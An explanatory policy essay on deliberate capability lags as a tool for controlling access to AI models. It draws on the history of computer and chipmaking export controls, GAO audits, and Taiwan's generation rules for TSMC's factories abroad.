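# Deliberate capability lag as a policy tool for AI

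## What a deliberate capability lag is

A deliberate capability lag is a policy that lets some people have a technology only once it is a set distance behind the best version. Governments have applied such lags to computers, chipmaking, fighter aircraft, satellite navigation and encryption, and in 2026 AI companies and the US government held back AI models in similar ways. The policy is a compromise between selling a technology freely and refusing to sell it, in which the seller keeps an advantage or gains some time and the buyer still gets something useful.

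### The parts of a lag rule

A lag rule, the instruction that a government or company issues, has four parts. The yardstick is the quantity used to measure the lag, such as months, product generations, computing speed or test scores. The frontier is the most capable version of the technology at a given time, whether or not anyone has released it. The distance is how far behind the frontier a version must be before access is allowed. The fourth part is the group of people the rule holds back.

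A simple rule in Taiwan shows all of these. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, is building factories in the United States, and in December 2025 a legislator in Taipei asked what would keep the core technology in Taiwan. Faa-Jeng Lin, deputy minister of the National Science and Technology Council, cited the "N-2 principle", under which only technology two generations behind the state of the art may go abroad. Each generation is a new manufacturing process, labelled with a length in nanometres that shrinks as the process improves. Lin said TSMC could take its 1.6-nanometre process abroad only if it developed a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre process in Taiwan, according to TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards* (2025).

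In this case, the lag is measured in generations, the frontier is TSMC's best process in Taiwan, and the required distance is two generations. The rule holds back those who want the newest chips made outside Taiwan, though they can still buy the chips. It leaves open how to count generations. By the labels alone, 1.4 is one step past 1.6 and 1.2 is two steps past it, so Lin's example fits a lag of either one or two generations. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* put the resulting delay at two or even four years, depending on how one counts generations.

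Whether a lag is measured in capability or in time matters when the pace of progress changes. Let F(t) be the frontier at time t and d the size of the lag. If the lag is measured in capability, the people held back may have anything up to F(t) − d. If it is measured in time, they may have anything up to F(t − d), the best that existed d months ago. Both limits rise with the frontier. Suppose the best AI models gain two points a month on some test. A lag of twelve points is then the same as a lag of six months. If progress speeds up to four points a month, the twelve-point lag shrinks to three months, while the six-month lag grows to twenty-four points.

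### Bans, pauses and safety tests

People under a ban, unlike those under a lag, never get the technology, however old it becomes. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner criticizes proposals to stop dangerous AI models from spreading at all. She treats a short delay as a very different policy from indefinite denial, which she expects to fail. Training the very best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast. Toner says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A ban on a fixed level of AI capability therefore tends to turn into a lag of unplanned length.

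The opposite can also happen. If an export limit names a fixed computing speed and nobody is responsible for raising it, the limit may start as a lag of a year or two and end as a ban on anything modern.

A pause stops the leading developers from advancing the frontier, while a lag restricts the followers. If developers paused for a year while a six-month lag was in force, everyone would have caught up by the middle of that year, but a lag of two generations would still be in place when the pause ended. A lag also does nothing about dangers that arise inside the leading laboratories, since work there continues at full speed. Toner similarly concedes that an argument about delay and adaptation does not address the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and sets that risk aside.

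A safety test bases access on findings about the technology, regardless of its age. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes such a test for AI models that anyone can download. Developers would decide how open to make a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting. A model might pass on the day its developer finishes it, or never. Real policies mix these forms. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic. The controls, which S&P Global (2026) described as temporary, worked like a lag while they lasted, but the government did not state how large the lag should be.

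### Buying time and keeping an advantage

Supporters of lag rules want two things from them, often at once. The first is time to prepare. Toner calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can act on it. Defenders could prepare for cyberattacks by training the operators of power grids and water systems and by building new AI models into defensive software. They could prepare for biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting that spread earlier.

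The other aim is a lasting advantage over a competitor. An older term for this is lead time. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) defines it as a technological gap in a critical area that the United States can sustain for years. The paper traces the idea to the Bucy report of 1976, in which a Defense Department task force urged controls on a specific list of critical technologies. The task force accepted that the Soviet Union would keep advancing and wanted to preserve a relative advantage. In September 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, took a harder line. He said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead, and that for advanced chips it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Taken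 literally, that goal doesn't specify how large the lead should be, so an official applying it could never decide that a product was old enough to sell.

The same lag can succeed at one of these aims and fail at the other. Suppose a new AI model can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and a twelve-month lag applies to it. If defenders need eighteen months to repair the systems at risk, attackers get the capability six months too early, even though the rule worked as written and the leader is still a year ahead. If defenders need only three months, the remaining nine add no protection against that danger, though they may still be valuable to a government in a military race. A lag meant to allow time for preparation should end, for a given capability, when the preparation is done, but the aim of lasting advantage doesn't imply any end date.

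Whether a policy worked can depend on its aim, as Cold War export controls show. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that agreed on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military peer. It is less clear whether CoCom helped keep a Western lead. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, then in charge of export controls at the Pentagon, estimated the American lead in electronics at roughly two to five years and partly credited the controls. But Soviet industry was also bad at absorbing the technology it did obtain, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of that weakness from the effect of the controls.

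Officials rarely say which aim they are pursuing. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little clarity or agreement on the goal of US chip export controls, partly because American politicians could agree on hurting China without settling the details. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) says that when nobody has defined what a control is supposed to prevent, the debate tends to drift from reducing threats to bargaining over industry and diplomacy. Without a clear aim, there is no basis for choosing the size of the lag or judging the result.

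### The people held back

Lag rules may target rival states, friendly foreigners or the public at home. A rival state has money, an intelligence service and a strong incentive to get around the rule. Friendly foreigners are usually easier to bind by agreement but have more standing to complain. Taiwan's chip rule falls heavily on the United States, a partner whose government wants advanced factories on its own territory. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reported that when TSMC announced a further $100 billion of American investment in July 2026, the Taiwanese government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan. The public at home waits when a developer or a government picks an early-access group, the people or organisations that may use a model before everyone else. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model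 Mythos to some US companies* noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

These groups are hard to separate in practice. The June 2026 order to Anthropic concerned foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, but the company shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

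Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) sorts people by what they would do with a model and how easily they could get one elsewhere. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal a model or find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly act when access is cheap and easy. Distributed defenders, including the many people who maintain the world's software, often have no other way to get a model. A rule that delays access for the domestic public delays a software maintainer and a fraudster in that country equally.

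### Export controls and AI models

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a control regime for AI chips in which national agencies would decide on each licence by looking at the chip's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. A government can add a lag rule to such a system by setting a threshold for chip specifications, above which sellers need a licence, and raising it as the frontier moves.

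Under US rules, technology can be exported without crossing a border. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country of nationality, according to *What is a deemed export?* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. An American laboratory may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer on its staff can work with a controlled technology.

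Which parts of AI can be controlled depends on how developers make and distribute models. A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the strength of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Using the finished model, called inference, also takes chips. But anyone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training, so a lag that depends on that cost can end if the weights are stolen.

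Developers release models in two main ways. They can publish the weights. Anyone can download the resulting open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Or they can keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The company can then monitor use and cut a customer off. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes openness as a spectrum with options in between, such as publishing the code that runs a model but keeping the weights private.

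Giving customers access to a model only through a server is not a complete safeguard. Even without seeing the weights, they can collect enough answers to improve a competing model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies can also use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it, so outsiders may not know how capable the most advanced models are.

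Export law was slow to cover models that people use remotely. The industry has relied on Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 for the view that using software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. The department's order to Anthropic nevertheless treated remote access as an export, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

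### Three questions to test

The lag written in a rule may differ considerably from the effective lag, which is the delay people actually face after accounting for leaks and substitutes. Some of that delay is natural lag, which would exist without the rule because followers usually trail the leader due to cost, skill or missing inputs. If a competitor would have been eight months behind anyway, a six-month lag rule would not delay it any further.

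Whether a lag makes people safer depends on whom it delays, for how long, and how people use the time. Commey starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get something comparable elsewhere. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, a restriction can delay the defenders for longer than the attackers. That alone is not enough to justify release, because open access also helps opportunistic attackers and a published model cannot be withdrawn.

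While the lag lasts, it gives power to the people who can use capabilities that others cannot, and to whoever decides who gets access, since they can change the rules. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 without warning and with no contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the best AI is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

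## Choosing what to measure: the limits on computer exports

From the early 1990s until 2006, the US government used one number, a computer's theoretical speed, to decide which machines companies could sell to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. The number was easy to write into a regulation, but it was a poor guide to what a foreign weapons laboratory could do with the machine, and it became worse as computers changed. Anyone designing a lag for AI must also choose a measure, and most of the candidates have weaknesses that computer regulators had already encountered.

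### A lead measured in years

Officials limited computer exports to preserve lead time, as the Bucy task force had urged in 1976. The task force also argued that officials should guard know-how more closely than products. A country that learns to make computers can build as many as it likes instead of having only the ones it buys. The Defense Department then drew up a list of militarily critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including computer networking, sensors and directed energy.

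The emphasis on know-how made the list hard to keep short. Officials can often tell whether a machine is going to an army, but knowing how to make chips is as useful to a television factory as to a missile factory. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the new emphasis widened American controls and led Washington to press its partners in CoCom, the Western export control committee, to widen theirs. Presidents also used the controls to punish Soviet conduct. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States asked its partners to restrict even personal computers with ordinary commercial uses. Members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to help the Soviet military, so officials found it safer to leave an item on the list than to remove it.

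CoCom's controls also leaked. Members could request an exception for a sale that seemed harmless, and during détente in the 1970s they made thousands of requests a year. One exception let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The French government excused those sales by saying the machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limit.

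Nobody could measure the lead very well. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Pentagon calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Maurice Mountain's 1978 estimate for electronics was two to five years, far below the Pentagon's figure for the mid-1970s. The estimates may cover different products, but they differ by so much that neither could have served as a legal limit. Exporters and customs officers needed a measure they could determine from the machine in front of them.

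### A speed limit for computers

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) recounts that until the mid-1980s American exporters needed explicit approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. The boom in personal computers made this unworkable, and regulators came to rely on a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated a machine's rating from its design rather than by timing it on a real task, so two computers with the same rating could differ a good deal in how fast they solved a given problem.

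In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and a few other allies needed no licence. The second tier, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. For the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy practically nothing. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limits rose. In the table below, the 1992 and 1994 figures applied to exports generally, and the later ones to civilian buyers in the third tier. From 1999 on, the dates are when the limits were announced.

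| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Chips that doubled in speed every eighteen months would have become about a hundred times faster over the same decade. The rest of the increase came from looser policy and from the growing practice of building one computer out of many chips. The last step in the table shows how officials chose the numbers. A popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, and officials reportedly raised the limit to that figure so that companies could sell it.

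Viewed as a lag rule, the policy had a measure and a group to hold back, but no stated distance from the frontier. Officials had to raise the limit when the market caught up with it. By 2004, a new desktop computer rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limit, a shop would have needed a licence to send many ordinary desktops to China.

### A floor and a ceiling

The 1996 limits drew on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Goodman and his co-authors. The study started from three "basic premises": some important national security problems can be solved, or solved well, only with powerful computers; some hostile countries have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems; and the computers have features that make it practical to control them. If any of these is false, no threshold makes sense.

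To test the premises, Goodman and colleagues looked for a range of computer speeds in which they all held. They began with a floor, the speed below which governments and companies could not realistically stop computers from spreading. The floor depended on what countries of concern could already obtain and on how hard a machine was to track. A small, cheap machine that thousands of customers buy through many dealers, and can upgrade themselves, is almost impossible to control. They allowed up to two years after a product's launch for such a market to develop, and put the floor at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

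To set the ceiling, the researchers listed the computing speeds that American programmes needed for nuclear weapons, code-breaking, weapons design and military operations, and looked for uses just above the floor. They found a group of research and development uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another group at about 10,000 that included battlefield surveillance, detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles. A limit above 7,000 would allow the export of machines needed for the research uses. The government could therefore choose a limit between 5,000 and 7,000, nearer the ceiling if it wanted to spare industry and nearer the floor if it wanted to be cautious.

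The study's forecasts implied that this range would soon close. They put the floor at about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and above 16,000 before 2000, which would be higher than both groups of uses. The study recommended recalculating the floor and ceiling at least once a year. A follow-up study in 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls still viable but much weaker. It was becoming hard to name a use that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that a controllable computer would make much easier.

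This method sets the floor and the ceiling without reference to the frontier, so neither would move if the world's fastest computer doubled in speed. The method is therefore a useful check on any lag rule, because a rule can keep buyers exactly two years behind the frontier long after the delay has stopped protecting anything.

### The auditors' objections

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, examined the 1995 study after American computers turned up in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) made two main criticisms. The first was that the study had no empirical evidence that computers below its floor were uncontrollable. For example, the study said tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, but never estimated what better tracking would cost. The second was that the study described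 only American military uses of computers, although the government had asked what countries of concern could do with them. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study considered everything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

The study's principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect data on foreign military computing, and that the study had recommended doing so. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave a fuller defence at a September 1998 hearing, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He said that "empiricism is in the eye of the beholder" and that the researchers held confidential company data they did not have permission to publish. That may explain the gap in the published evidence, but it does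 not answer the criticism, because nobody else can see the data.

Reinsch's better argument was that GAO had used the wrong test. GAO had looked for foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get a comparable product from a supplier outside the controlling country's reach, and found little. Japan and Germany had controls similar to the American ones, and the machines built in China, India and Russia were believed to reach only about 2,000–2,500 MTOPS. Reinsch replied that the uncontrollable machines were mostly American. Companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, many of them abroad, and several allied countries did not enforce American rules on resale. A limit near 2,000 MTOPS was defensible under the foreign availability test, but the Stanford test supported one more than three times as high.

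The Russian case gives some support to both sides. After Washington refused several requests to export computers for nuclear-related work, the weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 still got sixteen IBM machines, so a determined buyer could get around the limit. But the United States found out, an IBM subsidiary paid a fine of $8.5 million, and Russia moved the machines to a civilian computing centre in 1999. GAO had the stronger case when it charged that officials had ignored foreign military uses. Reinsch conceded at the hearing that officials had considered national security only after asking what they could control.

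A single speed limit on exported computers could not be right for countries at different stages of weapons development. In June 1998 the Department of Energy concluded that a computer's value to a nuclear programme depends heavily on whether the country has good data from past weapons tests. India and Pakistan had tested devices that May, so they could now make better use of machines rated at 1,000–4,000 MTOPS than they could in April. A country building its first simple weapon needed only a personal computer.

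### Linked machines

MTOPS worked best when a supercomputer was a single large machine from one of a few manufacturers. By the mid-1990s, buyers could easily get around it in two ways. They could order a computer below the limit and add processor boards later, often without the manufacturer's knowledge. Reinsch told the Senate that some machines sold below 1,000 or 2,000 MTOPS could reach 5,000 or 6,000 this way. Buyers could also connect many ordinary computers and split a problem among them, a method called clustering. Each machine was legal to export, and the rating on its licence form did not account for the other machines it would join.

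The components were even harder to control. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) pointed out that manufacturers made popular processors in runs of 100,000 or more and that hundreds could fit in a suitcase. One British chip, the transputer, had built-in links for connecting it to others, so the only practical way to stop buyers from combining transputers was to keep them physically apart. The paper also warned against assuming that a pile of chips was a supercomputer, since Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the software that made its parallel machines useful. Because the MTOPS rating ignored the buyer's skill, it understated what a skilled buyer could build from small machines and overstated what an unskilled one could do with a large machine.

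It is unclear how often buyers exploited this. In 1998, government agencies gave GAO no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded an American machine past the limit. A year later, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were clustering lower-end machines to gain speed. Both findings can be true because clustering legal machines did not break any limit.

To fix the limits, regulators considered rating each computer at the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, physically modifying machines to prevent upgrades, or restricting the networking equipment that joins computers together. The problem with the last option was that other countries sold the same equipment cheaply. By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had all called for an end to MTOPS. The think tank argued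 that no other single measure would work better.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom, nevertheless adopted another numerical measure, adjusted peak performance, and American rules followed in 2006. The new measure counts the high-precision additions and multiplications that scientific simulation needs. Its unit is the Weighted TeraFLOPS, a trillion of these operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor. It is simpler to calculate than its predecessor for machines with many processors, and it separates serious scientific computers from ordinary ones more reliably. But it is still a theoretical peak speed, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report the objection that moving to teraflops merely substituted one kind of relative speed for another.

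### Yardsticks for AI

Policymakers could measure an AI lag in calendar months, model generations, training computation, general test scores or results on tests of one dangerous skill. Months are the simplest measure, and they suit defenders, whose repairs take calendar time. But the policy has to define when the lag starts. If it starts at public release, a company that first uses a model internally for six months turns a twelve-month lag into eighteen months. If it starts when training ends, outsiders have to rely on the company for the date. A company eager to sell could also release a weak early version to start the lag sooner, then improve the model under the same name.

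Generations are a worse measure for AI than for chips, where each generation is at least a new manufacturing process. AI developers pick their own version numbers. Under a two-generation rule, a company could give two small updates new numbers so that it could sell an old model, or leave the number unchanged for years to protect its best work. Many developers also sell each generation in several sizes, and the smallest new model may be weaker than the largest old one.

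Training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the measure most similar to MTOPS. The US government chose it in January 2025 for a short-lived control on model weights. A developer can calculate it before the model exists, which is a great advantage. But it misleads in much the same way as MTOPS did, because it measures an input rather than ability. Better training methods produce the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed limit allows stronger models every year. Distillation can give a small model some of a large model's ability without as much training computation. Users can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or running many copies together, much as computer buyers added boards and built clusters. If a company starts from someone else's open-weight model, the rule has to specify whether the earlier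 training counts.

Test scores come closer to measuring what a model can do, but one point rarely represents the same difference in ability across the whole scale. As the best models approach full marks, their measured lead over weaker ones shrinks even if their real lead is growing. Scores also depend on how much time and which tools the testers allow. Developers usually want high scores, and some may train on the test questions to get them. Under a lag rule, however, a company gains from a low score on any model it hopes to sell to the people the rule holds back, just as a computer maker gained from shipping a machine with empty slots. A regulator who relies on the developer's own tests should expect the developer to run some of them half-heartedly.

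A test of one dangerous skill, such as breaking into a computer network without help, is the AI version of the Stanford ceiling. It suits a lag meant to give defenders time, because the people held back can have every other capability immediately. But it covers only dangers somebody has thought of. A model may also do badly on the test because its developers trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and a user with the weights may be able to train the refusals away. The danger may also depend on what else the user has. A model that can plan a laboratory procedure is more dangerous in the hands of someone with a laboratory, as a fast computer was more useful to a country with nuclear test data. A test of one skill measures too little for a lag meant to preserve a broad economic or military lead.

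Training computation is probably best used to choose which models to test, and skill tests to choose which to hold back. Regulators can then use the Stanford method to check whether holding those models back still makes sense. For AI, the floor is at least the ability of the best open-weight model, since nobody can recall that model. The ceiling for a given danger is the ability of the weakest model that would help someone cause it. Once an open-weight model passes that ceiling, limiting equally capable models no longer delays anyone able to download and run it.

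### Fixed time or a fixed gap

The choice between a lag in time and a lag in capability matters most when progress is exponential. If capability doubles every T months, the best model is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the one available to people held back by L months. Capability here means the length of task a model can finish, measured in hours of skilled human work, rather than a percentage score, which cannot keep doubling. If capability doubles every four months, a 12-month lag covers three doublings, an 8-fold gap. If it doubles every two months, the same lag covers six doublings, a 64-fold gap. When the best model can finish a 64-hour task, the people held back can use a model that finishes an 8-hour task in the slower case and a 1-hour task in the faster one.

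If the gap were fixed at 8-fold instead, faster progress would cut the delay from twelve months to six. That would be too short if defenders need a year to repair their systems. But a government that wants a steady advantage over a rival should prefer the fixed gap, because a fixed delay would hold buyers much further back than the government intended and give them a stronger reason to look for other suppliers.

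Faster progress also requires more frequent reviews. The Stanford researchers asked for a review at least once a year at a time when chip speeds doubled about every eighteen months, so speeds would rise by about 60 percent between annual reviews. To keep up equally well, a regulator would have to review an AI threshold every two to three months if capability doubled every four months, and about every six weeks if it doubled every two months.

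## Choosing how far behind: the generation rules for chipmaking

Around 2000, US officials tried to keep China's chip factories two generations behind the best in the world. The White House dropped that target in 2022 and sought the largest lead possible instead. Taiwan has a similar rule for TSMC's factories abroad, and its officials have described the required lag sometimes as one generation and sometimes as two. In both cases, the size of the lag depended heavily on how people counted generations.

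### An unwritten rule

In March 2001 the Commerce Department's undersecretary for export administration and a senior Pentagon official told GAO, the congressional auditor, that the government used its controls on chipmaking equipment to keep Chinese industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. No written policy set this gap. The export regulations told officials to approve most sales to China and to look harder at items that would directly help certain military missions, such as anti-submarine warfare.

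When GAO circulated a draft of its findings, the Commerce, Defense and State Departments all denied having a policy of keeping China's chipmaking two generations behind the state of the art. But Commerce conceded in its comments that it limited certain exports to equipment two generations behind, and that it had approved better equipment for factories in China wholly owned by American companies. Because no agency admitted to choosing the two-generation gap, none had to justify it. Since 1987, the government had not completed a study of whether other countries could supply this equipment.

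GAO counted a new generation each time the smallest features on a chip shrank by about 28 percent. If the best Chinese factory makes features of size C and the best American one makes features of size U, the gap is n generations, where U = C × 0.72ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the sizes GAO published in 2002 and in its 2008 update.

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Gap in generations |
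|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.1 |

GAO estimated that China was seven to ten years behind in 1986 and two years or less behind by 2002. By this calculation, the gap grew until the mid-1990s and then shrank by more than five generations in about seven years. It reached two generations in 1999, so Chinese factories were probably already closer than the target when the officials described that target to GAO. The Defense Department disputed that China was only one generation behind, citing a company's press release and a study that used 1997 data. GAO's estimate is better because it collected its figures from the manufacturers in 2001.

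### Why the gap closed

Foreign companies brought much of the technology to China themselves. Of the country's eight newest major chip factories in 2002, five were joint ventures with partners such as Philips and NEC, and foreign money paid for the other three. The Chinese government attracted investors with free land and low taxes, and the foreign owners trained Chinese staff.

The United States also had no agreement with its allies on this practice. Of the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, only the United States was concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. Members could sell what another member had refused to sell. In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a Chinese research institute a machine for making specialised chips used in missiles and satellites. The German company Aixtron sold the institute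 an equivalent machine. In 2001 the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC cancelled an order with ETEC of California because the licence was taking too long, and bought from a Swedish company instead. Commerce later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced machine than the one it had originally ordered.

American licensing was loose. From fiscal year 1997 to 2000, the government reviewed nearly $1.6 billion worth of applications to sell chipmaking equipment and materials to China and denied about half a percent of them by value. Licences typically limited the feature sizes a buyer could make, but American officials had not inspected any of this equipment in China for five years. The limits needed checking because engineers could tune a factory designed for 0.25–0.18 micron chips to make 0.18–0.13 micron chips. A buyer of equipment sold as two generations old could therefore end up only one generation behind.

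Even a well-enforced two-generation lag would not have kept China from making chips good enough for weapons. The processor in the F-22, then the newest American fighter, had 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what Chinese factories could make in 2002. Officials had defined the lag relative to the commercial frontier, but weapons designers were using much older chips. GAO did not endorse a two-generation lag and asked the agencies to do the missing analysis before choosing a lag.

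By 2008 China's best factory was about one generation behind, or one to two years. In December 2007 IBM had licensed SMIC its 45-nanometre process, the generation American companies were then using. Most of China's industry was much further behind. In 2006 about 82 percent of its capacity made chips four to seven generations old, and only about 7 percent of its output was within one generation of the frontier. China's lag would therefore have looked much smaller under a rule based on its best factory than under one based on volume.

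The 2008 update also described China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment, which later controls would exploit. Foreign suppliers accounted for nearly 97 percent of China's spending on this equipment, and the country had no domestic source of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The United States no longer made the most advanced lithography machines either, because a Dutch company had bought its last competitive manufacturer in 2001. Any serious control on lithography would therefore need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan.

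### The largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan rejected the "sliding scale" in September 2022, arguing that the strategic environment had changed and that advanced logic and memory chips were foundational to other technologies. If a chip is useful for nearly everything, including training AI models, officials will struggle to name a performance level that is safe to sell. The argument is stronger for AI than it was for the F-22, because the largest AI models depend on the newest chips.

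Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted equipment for Chinese factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. This replaced a moving threshold with a fixed one. The gap between that threshold and the most advanced chips grows with each new generation at TSMC, without any official having to decide how large the lead should be. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, had never sold one to China.

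SMIC kept advancing with older machines. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip, and by the end of 2025 SMIC had a process between TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre ones, which TSMC had reached in 2018 and 2020. TSMC was by then starting production at 2 nanometres. SMIC therefore entered 2026 about five to seven years behind, or two to three generations by TSMC's labels. In 2001 US officials wanted a lag of two generations, which they associated with three to four years. SMIC's lag is at least that many generations but well over that length of time, because each generation now takes longer.

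The 2022 controls cannot explain the whole gap. SMIC started making 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC began making chips at a similar level, so it was already further behind than GAO had found in 2008.

### Taiwan's rule for TSMC

Before Faa-Jeng Lin, the deputy science minister, cited N-2 in December 2025, other officials had described the rule as N-1, a lag of one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. *德州2031才量產 台灣已拚1.4奈米* (陳, 2026) recounts that the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told the legislature in November 2024 that Taiwan could insist on N-1. The economy minister, J.W. Kuo, said that Taiwanese law required a one-generation lead, according to The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Blocks TSMC From Making 2nm Chips in the US*. But Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* reported that the regulations at the time did not explicitly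 require one for chipmaking processes.

In April 2025 the legislature amended Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act to require companies to get government approval for certain foreign investments, including those above a set size and those that could harm national security or economic development (Taipei Times, 2025). heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US* noted that the wording was general and that the N-1 rule came from Premier Cho Jung-tai's remarks when the amendment passed.

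Official statements about the rules differed during 2025. In March, officials said the review rules were aimed at China, not the United States, according to DIGITIMES's *Taiwan reassures on advanced chip review rules*. That month Kuo told lawmakers that approval of TSMC's latest American investment was 99.9 percent certain, but that the company could not possibly make 2- or 1.6-nanometre chips in the United States in 2026 (Taipei Times, 2025). In April the premier said N-1 would apply to the American plants, but in December Lin cited N-2.

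The legal position in late 2026 is weaker than any of these statements suggests. Most of the amended act took effect in May 2025, but the Ministry of Economic Affairs' text leaves the start date of Article 22 to the cabinet, and Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) still said the cabinet would set it separately. After TSMC expanded its American plans in July 2026, the ministry promised to keep the company's most advanced technology and largest capacity in Taiwan, as CNA's *台積電擴大投資美國 經濟部：確保台灣3個優先* (2026) reported. Focus Taiwan's account of a similar promise by the cabinet doesn't mention a number of generations.

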